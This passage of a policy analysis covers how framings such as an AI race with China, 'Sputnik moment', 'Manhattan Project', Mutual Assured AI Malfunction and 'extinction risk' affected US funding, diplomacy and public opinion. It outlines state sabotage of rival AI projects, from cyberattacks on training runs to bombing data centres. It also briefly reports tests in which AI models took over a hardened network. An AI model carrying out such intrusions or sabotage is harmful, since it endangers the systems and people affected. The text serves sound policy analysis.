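Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In a 2024 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, about three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question's wording presented the careful option as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which must have made it more attractive. But in a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue his commission's work, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9 percent chose speed with fewer rules.

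Americans seem to see competition and cooperation with China on AI as compatible. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). On average, respondents mildly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and that it should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

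These polls did not compare people who heard about China with people who didn't. The closest evidence is Horowitz's finding that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read about rivals' programmes. A mention of China probably moves opinion on AI in the same direction, but overturning a majority of three to one or more would take a much larger shift than most framing effects produce.

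The race label has probably had more influence in Washington than among voters. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that China was the cause that united legislators and technology executives at a forum in March 2026. Kahn found that much of Trump's political base favoured regulating AI when he postponed the order.

### Talks on guardrails in 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI safety despite the talk of a race. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, the same month Trump postponed his order, but they signed nothing. In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US,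 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition.

The same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety and for people to keep the technology under control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Bessent's department had also helped draft the latest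 technology curbs.

Race language therefore leaves more room for cooperation than some critics claim. Leaders can speak of a race at home and of guardrails abroad, as American and Soviet leaders did during the nuclear arms race, when they agreed on a hotline in 1963 and missile limits in 1972. Those limits worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos from space, whereas the contents of a data centre are much harder to check. In terms of the two-player example, the talks would have to persuade each government that the other was more than two-thirds likely to hold back, but the new American chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

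## "Sputnik moment" and "Manhattan Project" in AI funding

Advocates of more public funding for AI often compare the present to one of two episodes in which the American government spent heavily on science and got results. A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's achievement that shocks a country into spending. A "Manhattan Project" is a large state programme like the one that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. Both episodes have well-documented budgets, so it is possible to check whether AI received similar funding.

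### What Sputnik led to

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. In December the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. Washington moved quickly. In February 1958 the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later paid for much early AI research. In July President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, which took over an aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a budget of about $100 million. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's budget from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

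Supporters had sought federal aid to education for years, but the House rejected bills to pay for school buildings in 1956 and again in 1957, only months before Sputnik. Those rejections are unusually clear evidence that the satellite made it possible to pass the education law. The law's title probably helped too, because putting "defense" next to "education" made the bill hard for conservatives to oppose. Stewart McClure, a Senate aide, later took credit for the title, which he called "God-awful".

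The phrase "Sputnik moment" came into use much later, and it has a weaker record of raising research funding than the satellite did. In January 2011, President Obama told Congress that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more money for biomedical research, information technology and clean energy, although no rival had just done anything startling. That August, Congress capped federal spending, and research budgets fell over the next two years.

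### AlphaGo, then DeepSeek

The first Sputnik moment in AI was China's. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Two professors who had advised Beijing on AI told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the match against Lee had been a sort of Sputnik moment for China. Two months after Ke's defeat, the State Council published its AI plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the core industry. The professors were close to the decision, but they also worked in the field that gained from it. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, made the comparison famous in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

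American commentators soon reversed the comparison and treated the Chinese plan as a warning to the United States. Few voters noticed the plan, however, and the comparison lacked a public event like the satellite launch until January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. This reasoning model performed about as well as OpenAI's best public one, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. On January 26 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and Trump spoke of a "wake-up call". Senator Chuck Schumer soon repeated the Sputnik comparison in the Senate.

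The comparison captures the surprise fairly well, but it captures what the surprise meant less well. Sputnik was a state project that showed Soviet rockets could carry a warhead to America, while DeepSeek was a private firm that published its model, so American companies could study and use it. Andreessen had called R1 "a profound gift to the world" two days before making the comparison.

### What Congress did about DeepSeek

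Lawmakers who cited DeepSeek mostly proposed to keep Chinese AI out.

| Proposal in 2025 | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (Hawley, January) | Ban trade and joint research in AI with China, with prison terms of up to 20 years | Still in committee at the end of 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (Gottheimer and LaHood, February) | Ban the app from federal devices | Not passed as a separate bill in 2025, but the defence law signed that December ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems |
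| No Adversarial AI Act (Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, June) | Stop federal agencies using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Not law by the end of 2025 |

States moved faster. Texas banned the DeepSeek app from government devices eleven days after R1 came out, and New York and Virginia did so in February. Such bans require almost no spending and have few domestic opponents.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, a figure that came from Eric Schmidt's commission. DeepSeek's release of R1 gave them an unusually strong argument for it, but Congress still did not come close to that sum. Four months after the release, Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57 percent. Congress refused to make most of that cut, but in 1958, after Sputnik, the same agency's budget had more than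 tripled in a year. The largest new sum was private. The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which they had obviously prepared before R1 came out.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The "Manhattan Project" analogy entered official texts two months before DeepSeek's release. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, is well respected in Washington, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. The first of the 32 recommendations it made on November 19, 2024, as MeriTalk quoted it, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating,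 which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first.

The commission borrowed the urgency of the Manhattan Project but planned to buy from existing companies. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong (2024) that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission offered little evidence for this, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke later found little sign of it. Two commissioners were still making the case for the programme to Axios (2025) the following February, but Congress did not set it up.

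The Energy Department took up the phrase "Manhattan Project" for AI. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) traces the department's origins to the original project. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched uranium, and said that the country was at the start of a second Manhattan Project.

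### The Genesis Mission's powers

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which puts Wright's department in charge of applying AI to science. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but does not mention AGI. The commission had recommended a Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people, while the order used the same label for helping scientists use AI that companies were already selling.

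Under the Genesis order, the energy secretary must build a shared platform of supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. He had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Other agencies are to align their programmes and share data. The order is a plan for coordination and gives nobody the powers of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves could claim priority for scarce materials, take land for secret towns, and borrow some 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for magnets. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. In the Genesis order, Trump's lawyers wrote seven times, in nearly the same words, that action depends on Congress having provided the money.

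### The Genesis Mission's money

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and in its most expensive year it took roughly 0.4 percent of U.S. GDP. The same share today would be around $120 billion a year. Scientific American pointed out that Trump's order set no budget and came amid deep cuts to research grants.

The Energy Department's first two funding rounds were worth $320 million for the platform and $293 million for research teams, according to FedScoop. The total is about 0.5 percent of $120 billion. Little of this funding was new. IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, found that most of it came from the department's ordinary annual budget. Some came from the 2025 budget law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

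In April 2026 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office to run the mission, up from nothing the year before. But the same request would have cut the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion. According to the House Science Committee, the science offices together would have gained $116 million, or 1.4 percent. The programme for biological and environmental research, which had supported the Human Genome Project, would have lost more than half its budget. The House's spending bill gave the new office no money and gave the Office of Science more than the administration had requested.

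In July the White House announced commitments of more than $5 billion. Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, reported that more than 15 agencies were taking part. A $1 billion partnership with Japan had come in June. The $5 billion was to come out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research spending was due to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. This meant a cut for scientists whose fields have little use for AI.

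The first awards came the same day. The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Universities led 168 of them and the department's own laboratories led 87. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. Selection does not commit the department to pay, according to a note at the end of its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

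On October 8 the department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and some smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). In one project, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its demonstration fusion machine. Another $30 million over three years will pay for robotics at four national laboratories. The same day, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is about 15 times the value of the 12 larger awards, but it isn't comparable with cash, because credits cost a company less than their list price and introduce scientists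 to its products.

### Does the wartime comparison mislead?

Physicists in 1942 knew what they were trying to make, and a single test in July 1945 showed whether they had succeeded. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," IFP objects, referring to the department's final list of challenges, which ranges from fusion energy to predicting water supplies. The overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

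The government also owned the Manhattan Project's plants and was their only customer, although companies such as DuPont built and ran them. In AI, companies lead and spend far more than the government does. On the day Trump signed the order, Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI capacity for its government customers alone, according to CIO Dive. Secrecy is also harder in AI, because competing laboratories hire each other's staff and sell access to their models. Even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies, who helped Moscow test its own bomb in 1949.

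Defenders can answer that the comparison is about urgency and coordination, as the order's wording suggests. Seventeen national laboratories and more than 15 agencies don't usually share data or agree on priorities. A famous name shows their directors that the president cares about this programme, and the Energy Department's laboratories are proud of the history behind it. Despite its complaints, IFP thinks the department may be better placed to coordinate and take on risks for others than to lead.

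There is some evidence for this. The first call for proposals drew the largest response in the department's history, and companies gave generously. But many researchers probably applied because they couldn't get money elsewhere. In July, lawmakers were asking about nearly $1 billion in grants that the National Science Foundation had held up. The plan is also older than the label. IFP notes that the Biden administration had proposed a similar programme under a less memorable name, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, which never got past planning, and that the laboratories were already working on most of the 26 challenges. The Manhattan Project comparison may have helped get a president to sign a stalled plan, but Congress has not yet provided much money for it.

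The analogy carries a more serious risk when applied to building AGI, because a crash programme might frighten a rival into attacking it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI. They expect that China would see such a project, conclude that the United States was seeking permanent dominance, and sabotage it, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. A critic of that doctrine popularised its name in the 1960s because the initials spell "MAD", whereas Hendrycks and his colleagues use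 "MAIM" for a policy they support.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible attacks on a rival's AI projects. A state would begin with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run or damage chips, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that this threat already exists and that governments should make the standoff more stable by telling rivals what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and models from terrorists and manufacturing more chips at home.

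Whether the threat of sabotage deters a country depends on how much sabotage would reduce its chance of getting superintelligence first, and on how high its rival thinks that chance is. Suppose country B would lose 100 if country A got superintelligence first, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that. If B does nothing, its expected loss is 50. If sabotage cuts the chance to 20 percent and brings retaliation that adds a loss of 20, B's expected loss is 40, so B attacks, and A has reason to hold back. If A has spread its work over many well-guarded sites, so that sabotage cuts the chance only to 40 percent, B's expected loss from attacking is 60, and B does nothing. B also does nothing if it underestimates A's progress. If B puts the chance at 30 percent and sabotage would cut it to 12, B expects to lose 32 by attacking and 30 by waiting.

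Critics have disputed both conditions. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, doubted in 2025 that sabotage could reliably stop a programme spread across many computers, and worried that the doctrine would encourage attacks. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that governments can't observe a rival's progress well enough. DeepSeek is a fair example, since its model shocked Washington even though the company published its methods. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, accepted the basic idea but thought the trigger too vague and too late. Hendrycks and his colleagues had pointed to the stage when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and by then a rival might have only weeks to act.

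Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required certainty, since nuclear powers deterred each other while leaving their red lines partly vague. They argued that a project large enough to matter would need enormous computing power and thousands of staff, which would make it hard to hide from spies. They also asked what the critics would do instead, since they consider both an unrestrained race and an unverified treaty worse. Their reply is stronger on detection than on timing, because a government that is unsure whether a rival is weeks or years from superintelligence may attack too early or not at all, and more spies would only partly solve that problem.

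Sabotage has probably become easier since 2025, judging by the British tests in which OpenAI's models took over a hardened network. But defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses.

The larger difficulty is that MAIM differs from the nuclear model. Mutual assured destruction deters a state from using weapons it already has by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, in peacetime, at something a rival is still building. The closer precedents are attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2009. Both targets were much weaker than their attackers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before its first bomb test, and decided against it. If that pattern holds, the threat of sabotage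 would restrain smaller countries more than it would restrain the United States or China.

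## "Extinction risk" and the charge that it distracts from present harms

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of October, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had both quoted it. The statement is much better known than "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks of the same organisation proposed later. Critics replied within days of its release that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, and this claim has been tested more directly than most claims about AI labels.

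### From "existential risk" to "extinction"

The older term, "existential risk", comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed a stolen car as a personal, endurable risk and the thinning of the ozone layer as a global, endurable one. An existential risk is global and "terminal", meaning that it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

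Bostrom's definition therefore covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. He listed a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might end suddenly. In his rough ranking it came fourth, behind misused nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

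The 2023 statement used "extinction" instead. The word leaves out part of what worried Bostrom, such as a permanent loss of human control without mass death, but people understand it without a definition. The statement is a single sentence that gives no probability, date, culprit or remedy. In Entman's terms, it defines a problem and does little else, which probably made it easier for people who favored very different remedies to sign.

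The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show people who worried about them how many others did too. In *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre also called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was missing, as was Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry who had just asked the Senate for more regulation.

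### What governments did with the sentence

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the statement on September 13 in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (2023). The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that she also proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. Rishi Sunak quoted the statement on October 26 in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before he hosted the world's first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He mentioned it after weapons, terrorism and crime, as part of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". LBC reported that he then told the public there was no reason to lie awake worrying about it yet. His domestic policy was "not to rush to regulate", a phrase that the Institute for Government, a London think tank, contrasted with his enthusiasm for the summit.

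The word "extinction" was not taken up much more widely. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. Diplomats in Geneva had similarly discussed "killer robots" under a different name.

Several of the policies also predate the sentence. Britain announced its £100 million AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, in April 2023. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and their joint statement already mentioned existential threats. Canada and France had proposed a panel like the climate one in 2018. The summit is the policy most likely to have resulted from the sentence, because Sunak announced it eight days later. But he had already heard the same warning in person from three of the sentence's most prominent signatories, so he might well have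 held the summit anyway.

### The charge

The complaint predates the statement. In a pre-2023 interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar observed that superintelligence is easy to tell stories about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. The complaint spread after the statement. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of existing harms. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, called the extinction scenario "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked attention. Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed errors in facial recognition, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' time. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, and the scholars Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made similar arguments.

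The critics' remarks make a stronger case together than any one of them does alone. Officials can deal with only a few problems at once, and they take cues from one another about which ones. Once they accept that AI might kill everyone, every other harm, such as software wrongly cutting off somebody's benefits, will always look minor. The remedies differ too. Testing future models for dangerous abilities does not help someone the police arrested because of a face-matching error. The companies gain from this shift in attention because they would rather discuss what a future system might do than answer for what they sell today, and because warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power.

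The claim that extinction risk draws limited attention away from present harms is plausible and follows Kingdon's account of agenda-setting. The claim that the industry promotes extinction talk out of self-interest is weaker, because some industry leaders also objected to it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems.

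Defenders of the label reply that extinction risk deserves attention even if extinction is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to spend some time on extinction, but it does not show that the time can be taken from other problems without harm. A critic could say that taking the largest disasters seriously even at low probabilities is how they come to crowd out the rest.

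### What 10,800 people said after reading the headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the charge that concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender.

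In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

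If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the catastrophe headlines should care less about present harms than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
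|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
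| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Only one of the six results on immediate harm suggests that they also distracted people from such harm. That result, a drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in June, in a larger experiment where each person rated every statement instead of one. The May drop was most likely due to chance, since the team tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Most of the other results lean the opposite way, which may mean that bad news about AI makes AI look worse in general.

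Participants also thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who took the question literally would presumably rate human extinction as worse than biased software, so the impact ratings may reflect general unease about AI more than a judgement of scale.

The experiments have two limits that bear on the charge. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give high ratings to all of them, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose. Participants were also members of the public, not legislators or people who award research grants, and Buolamwini's complaint was about money and legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, similarly concludes that the results count against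 distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Where the money and the attention went

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said when the Zurich results came out that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction of individuals from distraction of the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought events had not borne out either. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which dealt with dangerous future models and also with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. In the months after the statement, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and elections, though few advanced.

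Funders continued to support work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On November 1, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

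An AI governance researcher who leans towards the extinction-risk side of the debate also compared Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023. After allowing for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to tell apart from zero. The method works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe of the year after ChatGPT came out.

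None of this evidence shows how much money work on present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in AI of every kind was growing very fast, so that work could have gained money and still received less than it otherwise would have. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, and some of those made in 2023 were probably under discussion before the statement.

The summit's agenda is the clearest sign of displacement. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other included democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes are working, but could otherwise serve as an excuse to neglect these problems. Still, the summit was a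 single two-day meeting in a year of domestic bills and grants, and there is little support for the stronger charge that talk of extinction starves work on present harms.

Some people worried about extinction now make the reverse complaint. They think the word "safety" has become a liability with Republicans because of its association with bias and content moderation, and that concern about extinction has suffered as a result. The evidence for this claim is no better than the evidence for the original one, although Britain's AI Safety Institute did replace "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025.

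### The opposite complaint: nobody marches

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think extinction is a real danger but a bad slogan. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation. The paper gives three psychological reasons why the warning fails. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, so the speed of AI progress feels unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The film *The Day After* (1983) stirred people about nuclear war, but its audience knew about Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities.

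In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. In the resulting ranking, jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

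This method forces people to choose, which answers an objection to the Zurich experiments. But a ranking shows only that one message beat another. It doesn't show that either would get anyone to attend a meeting, and a message that comes last can still persuade. The researchers found that a single badly received sentence about a chatbot therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, so three sentences are weak evidence about the extinction theme too. Their focus groups also complicate the advice to talk about jobs. People cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

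Event attendance gives the complaint some support. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, contrasts the largest AI safety protest with small-town meetings about data centres, which organisers have had to move outdoors because the halls were too small. The essay also cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. That figure is uncertain, because Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on the same foundation's research, describe such concern as steady at around 60 percent.

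Other evidence suggests that the extinction argument can persuade people who give it their attention. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. But they reported their own change of mind just after reading one side of the case, which invites agreement.

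An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests that wording alone does little. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). One group read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the paper's "social progress" frame). Another read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (its "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both, and a fourth read neither. The researchers then measured support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it.

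Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Reading that AI might end humanity did not measurably lower support compared with reading neither sentence. Pictures had no effect by themselves but had some when combined with the text. Support was 2.70 among people who read the hopeful sentence beside pictures of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who read the frightening one beside a picture of a Terminator. This is close to Carpenter's result for "killer robots", and the explanation may be similar, since Americans had already seen decades of fiction in which machines try to exterminate people.

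### "Doomer" and "decel"

People who reject extinction warnings call those who make them "doomers" or "decels". In the 2000s, "doomer" was a common term among people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and some of them applied it to themselves. By 2023 it commonly meant someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. It caught on easily because AI researchers already joked about their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", comes from effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

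The investor Marc Andreessen gave this camp its best argument in June 2023, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers grew rich from the ban. He cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists and company heads who ask for government licences as the bootleggers. *Nature*'s editors were similarly suspicious of the companies, but they wanted rules for present harms, while Andreessen wanted companies to build as fast as they could.

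The word "doomer" was later used in the White House. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and two months later accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that suited it. Sacks wants almost no AI regulation, but critics who focus on present harms and want much more of it also use the word as an insult. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) treats "doomers" and "boosters" as two groups with the same inflated idea of what AI can do.

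The word "doomer" describes people as gloomy, so it can be used to dismiss them without addressing whether they are right. It is applied both to someone who wants a month of tests before a release and to someone who wants a worldwide halt. Its effect on policy is hard to isolate, because the administration that used it also faced lobbying, wanted to beat China and generally disliked regulation, and any of these would explain its decisions as well.

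### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). People who give up such jobs are much harder to accuse of advertising than executives who sign a warning and stay at their companies.

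Polls that month found widespread fear of AI. About two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported similar results from a Politico poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival.

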